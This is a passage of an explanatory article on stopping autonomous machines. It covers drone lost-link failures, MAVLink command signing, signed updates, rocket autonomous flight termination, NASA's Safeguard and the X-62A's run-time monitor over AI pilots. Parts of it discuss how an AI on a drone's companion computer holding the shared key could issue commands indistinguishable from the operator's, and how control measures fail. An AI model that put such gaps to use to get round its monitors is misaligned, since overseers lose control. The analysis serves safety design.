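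The Air Force's announcement gave neither a cause nor the distance the Reaper flew without control. The aircraft may have failed to carry out its lost-link rule, or the rule may have contained a bad route. Either way, stopping it required a fighter close enough to catch it before the border, and few drone operators have fighters.

### A helicopter that flew toward Washington

About 75 minutes into a test flight on August 2, 2010, operators at Patuxent River in Maryland lost contact with a Navy MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter weighing about 1.4 tonnes (FlightGlobal, 2010). The helicopter should have returned to base, but it flew 20 nautical miles (37 kilometres) in the wrong direction and entered the restricted airspace around Washington.

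The helicopter was flying at about 2,000 feet (600 metres) and had no reported conflicts with crewed aircraft, according to Flying's *Unmanned Navy Copter Goes Rogue in D.C. Airspace*. A Navy spokesman quoted in CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* said it was about 40 miles (64 kilometres) from Washington. The operators regained control by switching to another ground control station, then ordered it to land at a nearby Navy airfield.

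A Navy spokesman quoted in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* said the Fire Scout helicopter's automatic return "did not happen as planned". The Navy blamed a "software anomaly" that let the helicopter deviate from its programmed procedures. It restricted Fire Scout flights and developed a software fix.

Two things had to go wrong here. The operators lost the link, which the designers had expected, and the software meant to handle a lost link failed to do so. A watchdog probably would not have helped, because the helicopter was still flying under control at a steady height. The operators regained contact through a spare transmitter at a different ground station, which let them do what the lost-link rule should have done. The helicopter's own radio could evidently still receive commands.

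More triggers do not necessarily protect against a fault like this. In PX4, a lost link, a low battery and a flight-time limit can all activate the same Return mode. If Return contains an error, the drone will go the wrong way even if every trigger works. A backup is more useful if it ends the flight by a different method, such as landing on the spot.

### 630 miles without a pilot

The Army's RQ-7B Shadow is a surveillance drone with a wingspan of about six metres. On January 31, 2017, soldiers launched one at Fort Huachuca in southern Arizona, and it lost contact with its ground crew almost immediately. A hiker found it nine days later in a tree west of Denver, with a wing missing. It had flown about 630 miles (just over 1,000 kilometres), according to Stars and Stripes' *Questions hover over Army drone's 630-mile odyssey across western US*.

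The Shadow's usual range of 77 miles is the reach of its ground station's radio. The aircraft itself can stay up for eight or nine hours. Civil Air Patrol radar followed it for about 400 miles in five hours and ten minutes, an average of 77 miles an hour. At that speed the remaining 232 miles would have taken another three hours, for a total of just over eight. The Shadow therefore most likely ran out of fuel, though winds could have changed its speed and the Army had not released a finding when Stars and Stripes reported the case.

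The Army had also not explained why the Shadow failed to return. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on policy for unmanned systems, told Stars and Stripes that the aircraft's software can send it back to the launch point when the link fails. Because it didn't come back, he suspected that this emergency programming had failed and that the aircraft had probably kept flying in whatever direction it last pointed. The radar track only partly fits this explanation, because the Shadow flew east and then turned sharply north after crossing into New Mexico.

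Nobody could intervene, because the Army did not know the aircraft was still flying. According to CBS News' *Army drone missing from Arizona found in Colorado*, soldiers searched the area around the base, found nothing, and concluded that the Shadow had probably crashed and broken up there. The Reaper's controllers, by contrast, knew where to send a fighter. When a drone loses its link, people on the ground may also stop receiving its position, and they can easily assume that it is no longer flying.

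Any such flight ends when the fuel runs out, but the drone can travel very far before then. The Shadow came down at about eight times the range of its crew's radio. A larger aircraft with more fuel could go much farther, and running out of fuel does not ensure that a drone comes down away from people.

### When the rule fails along with the link

Designers can test a lost-link rule by switching off the radio on a healthy aircraft, but in a real accident a single fault may damage both the link and the aircraft's ability to respond. In August 2017 a crew permanently lost contact with an MQ-1B Predator, an older relative of the Reaper, about 90 minutes into a mission, and the aircraft crashed. Air Combat Command, which published the Air Force's investigation, reported that the most likely cause was a failure of the onboard primary control module. If a part like this handles communication and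 also helps fly the aircraft, its failure can disable both the link and the planned response.

A stored rule can also be out of date. Air Force Times' *Air Force investigation finds Reaper crashed after signal lost* (2018) describes a Reaper that had signal problems while coming in to land. The pilot had already switched off one of its modems, and another Reaper on the ground was transmitting at high power, which interfered with the remaining signal. The crew tried to update the aircraft's emergency mission, the route it flies when out of contact, but the update never arrived.

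About a minute later, the crew followed the usual emergency procedure and cut their transmission to the aircraft. The Reaper flew away from the airfield and crashed before they could restore the link. The procedure depended on the aircraft already having the right instructions on board.

If a small drone loses its radio link after the boat that launched it has moved, it may fly back to its launch coordinates and come down in open water. The operator could prevent this by sending the drone the boat's new position before the link fails.

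## Signed commands and signed updates

A drone that accepts a new home position by radio will also accept one from a stranger unless it can check who sent it. PX4 and many other autopilots exchange such messages with their ground stations through MAVLink, a message format that also carries orders to land, stop the motors or end the flight. Version 2 of MAVLink lets the sender sign each message.

### How a drone checks a command

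The official MAVLink specification, *Message Signing (Authentication)*, uses a 32-byte (256-bit) secret key stored on both the drone and the ground station.

1. The ground station combines the key, the whole message, a number for the radio link and a timestamp. It runs them through SHA-256, a standard function that turns any data into 256 bits. Changing one character of the input gives a completely different result, and the function's design is meant to prevent anyone from working back to the key.
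2. The ground station keeps the first 48 bits of the result as the signature. It sends the signature, link number and timestamp along with the message, which adds 13 bytes.
3. The drone repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key. If it gets the same 48 bits, the message came from someone who holds the key, and nobody altered it on the way.

Someone without the key could send random signatures until one is accepted. Each guess has a 1 in 2⁴⁸ chance of being right, or about 1 in 281 trillion, so at a thousand guesses a second this would take about 8,900 years on average. The key is more likely to be the weak point, because the specification lets operators make one from a typed phrase, and a short phrase is far easier to guess than 256 random bits.

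A signature alone can't stop someone from recording a genuine order to land and sending it again the next day, because the copy carries the same valid signature. The timestamp guards against this. It counts in 10-microsecond steps from the start of 2015 and rises with every message. A drone discards any message whose timestamp is older than the last one from the same sender on the same link, or more than a minute behind the drone's own time. Nobody can update the timestamp on a recorded message without the key, because the signature covers the timestamp.

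This works only if the drone keeps track of time, but some drones have no clock that runs while they are switched off. The specification recommends saving the latest timestamp about once a minute. After a restart, the drone uses either the saved timestamp or the time from its clock or satellites, whichever is later.

Replay protection can also reject a genuine stop order. If a relay holds the order for two minutes before passing it on, the drone discards it as too old, and the operator has to send a new one.

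### Off until someone sets a key

MAVLink signing is off by default. A PX4 drone with no key on its memory card accepts every message it receives, according to PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*.

On March 31, 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published an advisory on the flaw in PX4, *ICSA-26-090-02* (2026). It rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10, because anyone with access to an unsigned MAVLink connection could run commands on the flight computer. It lists transport, emergency services and the defence industry as the sectors concerned. CISA had no reports of public attacks using the flaw at the time. NIST's *CVE-2026-1579 Detail* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, traces the problem to MAVLink itself, which doesn't require authentication by default.

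PX4's *MAVLink Security Hardening for Production Deployments* calls the default "intentional for development and testing" and makes the company that builds the finished drone responsible for securing it. That company can turn on signing, use a radio that encrypts and authenticates everything it carries, or do both. PX4's maintainers also say that nobody has audited PX4's own signing code, although the protocol was audited when it was drafted.

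PX4 went without message signing for years. In the project's forum thread *Message Signing In PX4*, a user asked about a proposal to add it, which had been open since 2021. A developer replied that there were "probably better ways" to do what the user wanted.

ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, takes a similar position. Its *Security* document makes the user responsible for the command link and treats the ground station as trusted unless signing is on. It notes that a ground station's normal powers include stopping a drone's motors in mid-air and steering it into the ground. The maintainers therefore reject most reports of crashes caused by harmful commands, because the drone did what its ground station commanded.

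The maintainers have a reasonable case, since a manufacturer with a secure radio may not need a second layer of protection, and a developer with a drone on a workbench would find the keys a nuisance. But this leaves whoever assembles the drone to turn signing on. The drone flies just as well without it, so a builder who never reads the security page may not notice that it is off.

Signing can also lock out the drone's own operator. If the ground station loses its key, the drone rejects the station's stop command as it would a stranger's. PX4 offers no way to recover through software, because an attacker could use it too. Someone has to delete the key from the memory card or reload the software through a debug port, and neither is possible while the drone is flying. According to ArduPilot's *MAVLink2 Signing*, USB connections are exempt from signing, so an owner who has lost the key can plug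 in a cable and erase the drone's copy.

On both systems, an owner with physical access to the drone can switch signing off. Signing protects the operator's commands from outsiders, but it cannot make an unwilling operator accept a stop command from a regulator or the manufacturer.

### A genuine order that never arrives

A signature proves who sent a stop command but does not help the command arrive. When soldiers in Arizona lost contact with their Shadow drone, it flew to Colorado, and a valid signing key would not have let them stop it. Signatures do not help against jamming either, because the receiver cannot read the message to check it.

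A machine with an expiring licence goes to its safe state when its last signed permission to continue runs out, even if no message can reach it.

| Situation | Signed order to stop | Signed permission to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Link works, controllers want a stop | Stops when the order arrives | Stops when the last permission runs out |
| Link fails, controllers want a stop | Keeps going | Stops when the last permission runs out |
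| Link fails, controllers want it to carry on | Keeps going | Stops anyway |
| A stranger without the key sends a forgery | Ignores it | Ignores it |

As with Athena's heartbeat and the Army's kill switch, the choice depends on whether a needless stop would do more harm than a missed one. The two methods can also be used together. The order can stop the machine quickly while the link is up, and the permission limits how long it can run once the link is down.

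A permission needs the same protection against replay as an order. Otherwise, someone could record a permission on Monday and replay it on Friday to keep the machine running.

PX4 accepts ordinary MAVLink heartbeats without a signature even when signing is on, so that equipment that can't sign can still announce itself. A heartbeat shows that some device is present on the link, which is enough to detect an accidental loss of contact but not to confirm that the person in charge wants the flight to continue. Some proposals for AI chips would build an expiring licence into the processor itself.

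### Who holds the key

MAVLink's signing method is symmetric, so the same key makes and checks signatures. In PX4, the ground station, the autopilot and any camera or second computer that communicates with them share one key. Any device with the key can sign a message under another device's name, so a signature shows that the sender has the key but not which device sent the message.

If a drone's second computer runs an AI model, that computer needs the shared key to send movement commands to the autopilot. The autopilot therefore can't use the signature to distinguish the AI's commands from the operator's. Signing blocks commands from anyone without the key, but it can't enforce the separate permissions that keep an AI from changing the autopilot's safety settings.

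The shared key is also at risk if someone captures a drone. PX4 stores it in a file on the memory card, and anyone who has the card can read it. If a company uses one key for fifty drones, a person who captures one can sign commands for all fifty. The company then has to load a new key into each of the others by a signed message. PX4 does not accept key changes while a drone's motors are armed, so a drone in the air keeps the old key until it lands. Giving each drone its own key limits the loss to one aircraft, but the company then has more keys to manage. MAVLink permits separate keys, though its standard C and Python libraries handle only one key per link.

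A public-key scheme uses a private key to make signatures and a matching public key that can only check them. The owner keeps the private key in an office and puts the public key on every machine. Someone who captures a machine gets the public key but cannot use it to sign orders to the rest of the fleet.

PX4 uses this method for its software, but its built-in command signing still uses the shared key. PX4's *Bootloader Secure Boot* describes how the bootloader, the small program that starts the autopilot, checks each release before running it. The manufacturer signs the release with a private key, and the bootloader checks the signature with a public key. If the signature is missing or wrong, or the software has changed since the manufacturer signed it, the software doesn't start. The drone stays on the ground, where someone can load a good copy over USB. This is about as safe as stopping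 a drone can be, but the check happens only at start-up.

Keeping the private key elsewhere doesn't protect the captured machine. According to PX4, an exposed debug port lets someone replace the software and bypass every check in it. Public-key signatures are also larger. Those in PX4's bootloader take 64 bytes, while the signature in a MAVLink message takes 6. The extra size matters for a drone that receives many small commands a second over a slow radio, but not for a permission that arrives once an hour.

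Where the key is kept matters even more for permission to continue. A machine that holds only a public key can check a permission but cannot create one. With a shared key, it can also create one, so the scheme is only as secure as the barrier between the AI and that key.

### When the manufacturer's own update is the problem

Updates are the other way new instructions reach a machine, even one that is usually offline. Two attacks in 2026 showed why a drone's owner might want more proof that an update is genuine than the name of the website it came from.

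On July 24 an intruder took control of the internet address records of CubePilot, an Australian maker of flight controllers. Visitors to its sites could have reached the intruder's servers instead. The intruder had also obtained certificates that browsers use to confirm a site's identity. According to SC Media's *CubePilot hit by DNS hijacking attack, warns of potential credential theft* (2026), the company regained control the same day. It told customers not to install any software downloaded on July 24 or 25 until it had finished its checks. A flight controller that requires updates to be signed with a key kept away from the website could reject a substituted file from any server.

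In November hackers broke into the German drone maker Quantum Systems and planted malware in updates to its Qbase software, which Ukraine and the German armed forces use. The company said there was no risk (Udinmwen, 2026, *Hackers slipped malware into a German drone maker's software update*), but the German military stopped flying the drones (Paganini, 2026, *German Military Grounds Quantum Systems Drones Following Reported Cyberattack*). Signatures protect less well against a break-in at the manufacturer than against a hijacked website, because if malware gets into an update before the company signs it, every drone will accept it as genuine.

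### Signed updates on an isolated Raspberry Pi

*Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) describes an October 2026 experiment that tested how well a small offline computer can check the updates it receives. The computer was a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, running language models that answered questions from a stored collection of documents. It had no motors to control, and the experiment did not test stopping a robot. The results are relevant because signed updates and signed permissions need many of the same checks.

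The study sorts AI systems into five classes by their connection to the outside world. The last column of the table below applies those classes to a stop order that must travel by the same route as the updates.

| Class | Connection | When a stop order could arrive |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Constant link to the cloud, where some or all of the AI runs | At any time |
| C1 | Cloud within reach, but the AI runs locally | At any time while the link is up |
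| C2 | Works offline and synchronises periodically | At the next synchronisation |
| C3 | No routine two-way link; updates come by a controlled channel or on storage media | At the next approved transfer |
| C4 | No physical connection to outside networks | When somebody carries it in |

A signed stop order adds little for a robot in C4, since the person who brings it could press the emergency stop instead. A signed permission is more useful there because it expires if nobody comes to renew it.

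Feretzakis and Papaspyridis approximated C4 by cutting the software off from the network, though they didn't reproduce the physical security of a truly isolated site. The updates were "knowledge packs", bundles of documents with a search index and a signed list of their contents. Preparing the 950 passages in the main pack for searching took the Pi almost 29 minutes, while checking a finished pack took about 4.5 milliseconds. A publisher can therefore prepare packs on another machine, so that the offline machine only has to check them.

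They then gave the Pi nine packs that it should have refused. A basic check, which looked only for a trusted signature and unaltered files, caught three: one signed with an unknown key, one with a changed passage, and one with the wrong index. It accepted the other six, including an old version, a repeat of the current version, an expired pack, and two signed with a key the publisher had withdrawn. A stricter check, which also covered version numbers, expiry dates, withdrawn keys and compatibility, refused all nine and took almost no extra time.

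An early version of the stricter check accepted one of the packs signed with the withdrawn key, because it didn't confirm that the key it looked up was the one that had made the signature. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found the mistake in review, fixed it and reran the tests. A robot's designer could easily make a similar mistake in a stop mechanism, and ordinary use would never reveal it.

Rising version numbers prevent a machine from going back to an older pack, but they don't help it detect that someone is withholding a newer one. A signed order to stop has the same problem, because a machine can't detect an order it never received. An expiry date limits how long an old pack stays valid, but only if the machine's clock is right. The experiment didn't test what happens if an attacker resets the stored version number. For simplicity, the Pi generated its own signing key, which a real publisher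 would keep off the device.

The last pack had a valid signature and false contents. It added 150 passages with wrong answers to 30 questions that one of the models had answered correctly. Both checks accepted it, as expected. The model then answered none of the 30 correctly, giving the planted answer to 14, declining to answer 15 and getting the remaining one wrong in some other way. A robot's signature check will likewise accept a permission that should have lapsed, or a stop sent to the wrong machine, if someone with the right key signed it.

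## Rockets that decide on board when to destroy themselves

US launch sites long relied on a radio command to stop a stray rocket. At Cape Canaveral in Florida, safety officers followed each launch from consoles beside mission control. If the rocket went the wrong way, "they would actually turn a key and destroy the rocket", Colonel Pat Youngson of the US Space Force said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Automating Launch Safety Is Helping the Space Force Speed Up the Tempo*. Turning the key sent a destruct command to a receiver on the rocket, which set off explosive charges.

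Most rockets that leave US launch sites today carry a computer that decides whether and when to destroy the rocket. Engineers call it an autonomous flight termination system or an autonomous flight safety system. It follows fixed rules and uses no machine learning.

### Why the launch sites gave up the radio command

A safety officer has to wait for radar and radio data to reach the control room, judge what they mean, and send a command back. Brian Hall of NASA says the decision alone takes a person three to five seconds and a computer milliseconds (O'Callaghan, 2023, *Termination shock*). Once the rocket is below the horizon, the officer may have no data at all.

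Officers can also fail to destroy a dangerous rocket or end a flight needlessly. In February 1996 a Chinese Long March 3B rocket drifted off course just after liftoff and crashed near a village. The government reported six deaths, but independent reports suggest hundreds. The rocket carried a destruct system, but Wayne Eleazer, a retired US Air Force officer, told O'Callaghan that China chose not to use it for fear of hitting valuable buildings near the launch site. In May 2017 a safety officer ended the first test flight of Rocket Lab's Electron after four minutes because contact had failed. The company later traced the missing data to a programming error in ground equipment that an on-board system would not have needed.

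The ground network was also slow to prepare. Setting it up for a different rocket often took 72 hours, according to a retired Air Force colonel whom O'Callaghan interviewed. *Air Force Eastern Range innovates, expedites access to space* (Herman, 2017) adds that the equipment was ageing and that fewer staff were handling at least as many launches as before.

NASA flew an early autonomous system on a small research rocket in New Mexico on April 5, 2006. The first launch from Cape Canaveral to use one was that of a SpaceX Falcon 9 on February 19, 2017. Wayne Monteith, who oversaw that launch for the Air Force, told O'Callaghan that it was "very tense", although he had studied the data and was confident that the system would work.

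In August 2019 the military expected every rocket to have an autonomous termination system by 2023, according to *Eastern Range updates ‘Drive to 48’ launches per year status* (Gebhardt, 2019). That November General John Raymond, soon to lead the new Space Force, signed a memorandum that set a deadline of October 1, 2025 for companies using the military's Florida and California ranges, Defense Daily reported. Vandenberg Space Force Base's *Flight Termination System*, a web page for launch companies, gives the same date and lists resilience, cost and capacity as the reasons. According to a planning document on the site of AFWERX, the Air Force's innovation office, the spaceports will stop providing ground-based termination at the end of fiscal 2030. They can apparently still support rockets without an autonomous system for five years after the deadline.

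The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, is more open to the older arrangement, in which a safety officer decides when to destroy the rocket. Its *Flight Abort Rule Development* includes the officer's decision time among the delays a company may have to allow for.

### From the sensors to the charges

A presentation on the site of UNOOSA (2019), the United Nations office for outer space, outlines the parts of an autonomous system. They work in this order:

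1. Satellite receivers and inertial sensors measure the rocket's position and movement. Inertial sensors track acceleration and rotation without any outside signal. The system has spares in case a sensor fails.
2. Two or more processors receive these measurements and check them against rules that engineers loaded before launch.
3. If the rocket breaks a rule, the processors issue a destruct command.
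4. The command passes through a safe-and-arm device, which keeps the explosives disconnected until the system needs them.
5. The charges rupture the propellant tanks and the engines shut down.

The rules concern where the rocket is and where its wreckage would land. The main kinds are:

| Rule | What the processors check | When it fires |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The rocket's present position | The rocket leaves its permitted area |
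| Impact limit | Where the rocket would land if its engines stopped now | That point crosses a line protecting people |
| Gate | Whether the rocket has crossed a set line on its route | The rocket misses the line |
| Loss of data | The time since the last usable position | The rocket could have reached a protected area in the meantime |

Gates are useful when a route to orbit crosses inhabited land. If a rocket passes through the gate, it is on course and fast enough to cross the land quickly, so the system can let it continue. If it misses the gate, it has to come down before it reaches the land.

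NASA's *Considerations for Using Autonomous Flight Termination Software in Crewed Launch Vehicles* (2024) describes software made up of a common core that evaluates the rules, a "wrapper" that fits the core to a particular system, and a data file for each mission. Engineers can therefore reuse a tested core and concentrate on the new file. In 2024, the Space Force had approved only this core.

NASA also designed a hardware unit and gives the plans to US companies for free. It had made 46 agreements to share them, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable*, and one recipient, Sagrad, sells its own version. The NASA unit first flew in January 2023, on an Electron rocket.

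### A rule that fires ten kilometres early

Suppose a rocket is 8 km above the sea and climbing at 300 metres per second when a steering fault turns it toward a coastal town. It is still 10 km from the impact limit that engineers have drawn offshore.

The processors continually calculate where the rocket would land without its engines. To keep the sums simple, take gravity as 10 metres per second squared and ignore air resistance. The rocket would coast upward for 30 seconds, peak at 12.5 km, and fall for another 50 seconds. During those 80 seconds it would keep moving toward the town at its present horizontal speed:

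- At 100 metres per second it would land 8 km ahead, short of the line, so the rule does not fire.
- At 125 metres per second it would land 10 km ahead, exactly on the line, so the rule fires.

The rocket is still 10 km from the line when the charges go off. A rule that checked only its current position would not set them off until the rocket crossed the line, and the wreckage would then land far beyond it. Breaking up the rocket ends the thrust that was pushing the landing point toward the town, though the pieces still fall.

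Now suppose a safety officer takes four seconds to decide, while the rocket keeps climbing at the same rate and its speed toward the town increases by 10 metres per second every second. By the time the officer acts, the landing point is about 4 km past the line. To allow for this delay, engineers would have to draw the line 4 km farther out to sea, which might mean destroying rockets that could have recovered. The UNOOSA presentation lists wider limits as an advantage of the on-board system, made possible by the three to five seconds it saves.

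### What the guidance computer cannot do

UNOOSA describes the termination system as "independent" and "self-contained". It has its own processors and measurements, so it can keep working if the guidance computer, which steers the rocket, crashes or miscalculates the rocket's position. The guidance computer also has no command to cancel a destruct decision or change a rule in flight. In PX4, the same autopilot checks the boundary and steers, using one position estimate for both, so one error can affect both.

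The system makes its decision on board, so it needs no link to the ground, and jamming the old command frequency would have no effect. It still relies on satellite signals for positioning, which is one reason to carry inertial sensors. Their position estimate drifts with time, but it can fill a gap in the satellite signal.

Nobody can correct a rule after liftoff, so people have to find mistakes beforehand. Vandenberg gives launch companies a timeline and a set of test cases for validating each mission's data. Safety staff still have a display to watch on launch day.

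These reviews also restrict the owner. A launch company that builds a rocket could leave the charges out, just as someone building Athena from the public plans could omit its stop board. But the company needs permission from the range and usually a licence from the FAA, and it can hardly launch a large rocket in secret. Inspection and law therefore provide most of the protection against the owner. That protection would be much weaker for a machine that someone can build in a garage and fly from a field.

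### Forty seconds over the Gulf of Mexico

On April 20, 2023, SpaceX launched its 120-metre Starship rocket from Texas for the first time. Several engines failed, SpaceX could no longer steer the rocket, and it began to tumble. The autonomous system issued a destruct command, but the rocket stayed in one piece.

Elon Musk, SpaceX's founder, said the delay before the rocket exploded was about 40 seconds. In a frame-by-frame timeline in O'Callaghan's article, the self-destruct system activates at 3 minutes 12 seconds and the rocket explodes 47 seconds later, at 3 minutes 59 seconds. Fortune (2023) reported a delay of "nearly a minute". The FAA (2023) mentioned only "an unexpected delay" in its letter closing the investigation.

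The sensors, rules and processors appear to have worked. According to a SpaceX statement reproduced by Tesla Oracle, the command "fired all detonators as expected". The explosion was too weak to break up the largest rocket ever flown. Musk said the system took far too long to rupture the tanks and needed a much longer detonation cord, a tube of explosive that cuts the tank open. He thought thicker air at lower altitude had helped destroy the rocket. Neither SpaceX nor the FAA published a full technical explanation.

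The rocket was over the sea and nobody was hurt. In the worked example, a 40-second delay with the engines still pushing toward the town would have moved the landing point about 55 km past the line. Peter Beck, Rocket Lab's chief executive, called the Starship delay "your worst nightmare" and told O'Callaghan that such a disaster near a launch site would have grounded the whole industry.

The investigation produced 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the termination system. SpaceX said it had "enhanced and requalified" the system, and in mid-September 2023 it began installing a new one on the next Starship.

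The later record is better, though the public evidence is thin. On the second flight, in November 2023, the system triggered after the upper stage's engines shut down, according to an FAA account in MyRGV. The seventh flight, on January 16, 2025, tested the system without a working link. A fire shut down most of the upper stage's engines, and SpaceX lost contact before the ship broke any destruct rule. The ship broke up about three minutes later. In a report reprinted by SatNews (2025), SpaceX concluded that the system had triggered by itself and that the breakup was within expectations.

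Officers on the ground would have had no data from the ship to guide them during those three minutes. But SpaceX did not give the time between the trigger and the breakup, so outsiders cannot directly compare the new charges with the old ones. After the eighth flight, in March 2025, CBS News reported that it was still unclear whether the destruct system or the stress of falling had broken up the ship. Boosters also exploded on reaching the sea (Cameron and Kovac, 2026, *SpaceX launches Starship on successful test flight*), and again that November (Barker, 2026, *SpaceX Starship blasts off from Texas as Super Heavy rocket explodes*). These explosions are little evidence of whether the charges would work in the air, because they happened on impact.

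### A boundary checker for small drones

NASA applied the same separation to small drones in a project called Safeguard. US rules at the time barred small drones from flying above 400 feet (about 120 metres) or within five miles of a commercial airport, but Young, Dill and colleagues point out in *SAFEGUARD* that such rules are hard to enforce.

Safeguard is a separate device that checks the drone's flight against preset limits, such as areas to stay inside or keep out of, a maximum height and a maximum speed. Dill, Young and Hayhurst gave it only a few functions so that engineers could verify each one. Safeguard also does not rely on GPS alone.

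According to insideHPC's *NASA’s Develops SAFEGUARD Safety Net Technology for Drones* (2017), a drone that nears the edge of its permitted area is supposed to turn back. If it doesn't, the Safeguard device brings it down before it crosses the boundary.

Safeguard would therefore have to act early, as with the rocket. A drone that loses power at a height of 45 metres takes about three seconds to fall. If it were flying forward at 15 metres per second, it would travel another 45 metres in that time, ignoring air resistance, so Safeguard would have to cut the power at least 45 metres before the line. Wind or a delay in the electronics would require a larger margin.

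NASA used formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about a program, to check the code that detects a boundary and recognises a violation. A proof can cover every flight that fits its assumptions, whereas tests cover only a limited number. MathWorks (2017) also describes Monte Carlo evaluations, in which NASA ran the code on many randomly varied cases. Neither method can show that the operator drew the boundary in the right place.

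In one flight test, Safeguard shut down a drone in the air, and it fell into a net the researchers had put up. According to NASA, one researcher described the drone as "damaged but considered potentially repairable". Without the net, the fall would have wrecked it.

NASA planned a contest for August 2020 to show Safeguard to small businesses. Safeguard does not appear to have become standard equipment since. The Space Force gave launch companies a deadline, but most drone buyers have no comparable reason to pay for a device that might crash their aircraft. An owner can also unplug the device, though an AI model steering through the autopilot cannot.

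### Destroying a rocket that was fine

A termination system can fail by not destroying a dangerous rocket or by destroying a healthy one, and protecting against one failure can make the other more likely.

Suppose a rocket has two termination units, and either can set off the charges. Each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of firing by mistake during a flight. If their faults are independent, the results depend on whether one unit is enough to fire:

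| Arrangement | Chance of failing when needed | Chance of firing by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| One unit alone | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Either of two can fire | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 500 |
| Both of two must agree | About 1 in 50 | 1 in a million |

Termination systems on uncrewed rockets are designed to risk an accidental firing rather than a failure to fire. NASA (2023) calls them "fail-destruct" because a fault may end in destruction. This is defensible when the alternative is a rocket landing on a town and an accidental firing would destroy only the rocket and its cargo. The Space Force does not even require anyone to monitor the safeguards against accidental firing during flight, since such an accident would not endanger the public or the ground crew.

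On a crewed rocket, an accidental self-destruct could kill the astronauts before their escape system had time to work. NASA therefore wants the firing circuits on these rockets to withstand any two faults without setting off the explosives. A crewed system may also have to delay the explosion while the capsule escapes, or let a person override it, which gives up some of the independence that makes the uncrewed version dependable.

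Destroying a rocket can endanger other people even when it is the right decision. ProPublica found that two Starship explosions in 2025 forced the FAA to close airspace with little or no warning, and that one aircraft with 283 people on board ran low on fuel. The FAA's guidance on abort rules includes a section titled "Abort Should Never Increase Risk". In January 2018, a European Ariane 5 rocket took off in the wrong direction and passed over the town of Kourou in French Guiana. Nobody destroyed it, and its satellites reached orbit, though a lower one than planned. If a strict boundary rule had triggered the rocket's destruction, burning wreckage might have fallen on the town.

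The equipment is a bigger burden on a small drone than on a large rocket, because every extra gram shortens the drone's flight. Certification is harder to scale down than the equipment. Companies can share one approved software core instead of each writing their own, but someone still has to test the hardware and validate the data for every mission, and changing the explosive charges can mean qualifying the system again. A drone maker would have to recover the cost of this work from aircraft that may sell for a few thousand dollars, rather than from a rocket worth tens of millions.

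The rules also cover only dangers that someone foresaw. On its seventh flight, Starship burned for minutes without breaking a destruct rule, because the rules concerned where it would land and it was still on course. That was reasonable for a ship high above the ocean. The gap would be more serious on an AI-run drone, because a boundary checker would not detect a wrong target inside the permitted area. More rules would help only if a simple device could measure what they forbid, and each new rule would create another way to bring down a healthy drone. Designers can reduce the risk of losing a healthy drone by having the monitor take over the controls and fly it to safety, but this requires a backup system that can fly the drone.

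## A separate safety monitor over an AI pilot

The US Air Force tests AI pilots in the X-62A, also called VISTA, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 at the Air Force Test Pilot School in California. AI agents trained in simulation have flown it since December 2022. A simple, separately checked run-time monitor tracks the flight and takes control from the AI when the jet nears a limit. A rocket's destruct system makes similar checks, but the X-62A has people on board and has to land afterwards.

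### More than 200 limits

The X-62A first flew in 1992, long before it had an AI pilot. Engineers used it to imitate other aircraft by running experimental control software on a second set of computers beside the F-16's own. That software might be wrong, so they needed a way to cut it off. *VISTA* (Thurling and Landers, 2001), a set of slides about the jet, shows a disengage control for the pilot and a set of automatic monitors, both ahead of the actuators that move the control surfaces.

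According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, the monitors check more than 200 limits. When the jet gets too close to one, a "safety trip" follows:

1. The trip disconnects the experimental controller.
2. The system steadies the aircraft.
3. Control passes to a human safety pilot, who sits in the rear cockpit with the primary flight controls.

Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that after a safety trip "things still look like they're going bad initially" before they slowly improve. The Air Force gave the jet more powerful computers in 2022 to run neural networks, but it did not change the safety trips.

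The monitors limit how much of the aircraft's performance the AI can use. In 2001 the jet could pull 6.8 g (6.8 times the force of gravity) with the experimental computers in control, while an ordinary F-16 can pull about 9 g. But the monitors also let engineers change the experimental software quickly. Calspan's *VISTA In-Flight Simulator* (2005), a brochure from the company that maintained the jet, says the experimental computers are not critical to flight safety, so new software doesn't need extensive checks before it flies. Thurling and Landers say changed software can be ready to fly in under an hour.

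A separate safety monitor suits neural networks, which developers retrain often and cannot check line by line. The Aviationist's *AI Agents in Action* (2024), an interview with the drone software company Shield AI, describes a four-week period in which the team changed more than 30,000 lines of flight-critical software and adjusted up to eight million numbers in each agent's network. The team could hardly have worked at that pace if every change had needed the approval that flight software normally gets.

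### From simulated dogfights to real ones

The first AI flights took place between December 1 and 16, 2022. The Air Force Research Laboratory counted twelve flights. Some agents fought a simulated enemy at long range, and others practised dogfighting (close-range air combat) against simulated AI opponents. The agents kept the jet inside its assigned airspace. DARPA (2023), the Pentagon's research agency, quoted a team member who reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results".

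AI agents beat human pilots five times out of five in simulated dogfights, according to Defense News (2024), but nobody had yet trained them to follow safety guidelines. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* adds that the simulations had no rules against overloading the airframe. That omission could have been dangerous in a real aircraft, and the developers added such rules before the live flights.

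Training made the agents less likely to approach a limit, and the separate monitor was there in case the training failed. The monitor was still necessary because a network usually follows a rule it has learned, but may not in a situation unlike those it trained on.

In September 2023 an AI agent flying the X-62A fought an F-16 flown by a human pilot. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls the tests the first of their kind in the air. Kohler's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024) reports that the team began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the jets came within 2,000 feet (610 metres) of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. That was probably their combined speed, in which case they would have closed that distance in 1.1 seconds. A safety pilot who needed a second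 to notice a mistake would have had almost no time to correct it.

Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to switch the AI off during the dogfights. DARPA's programme manager, Ryan Hefron, told reporters that the pilots hadn't needed to take control from it during the preparatory flights either. He declined to say who won, because the results were classified.

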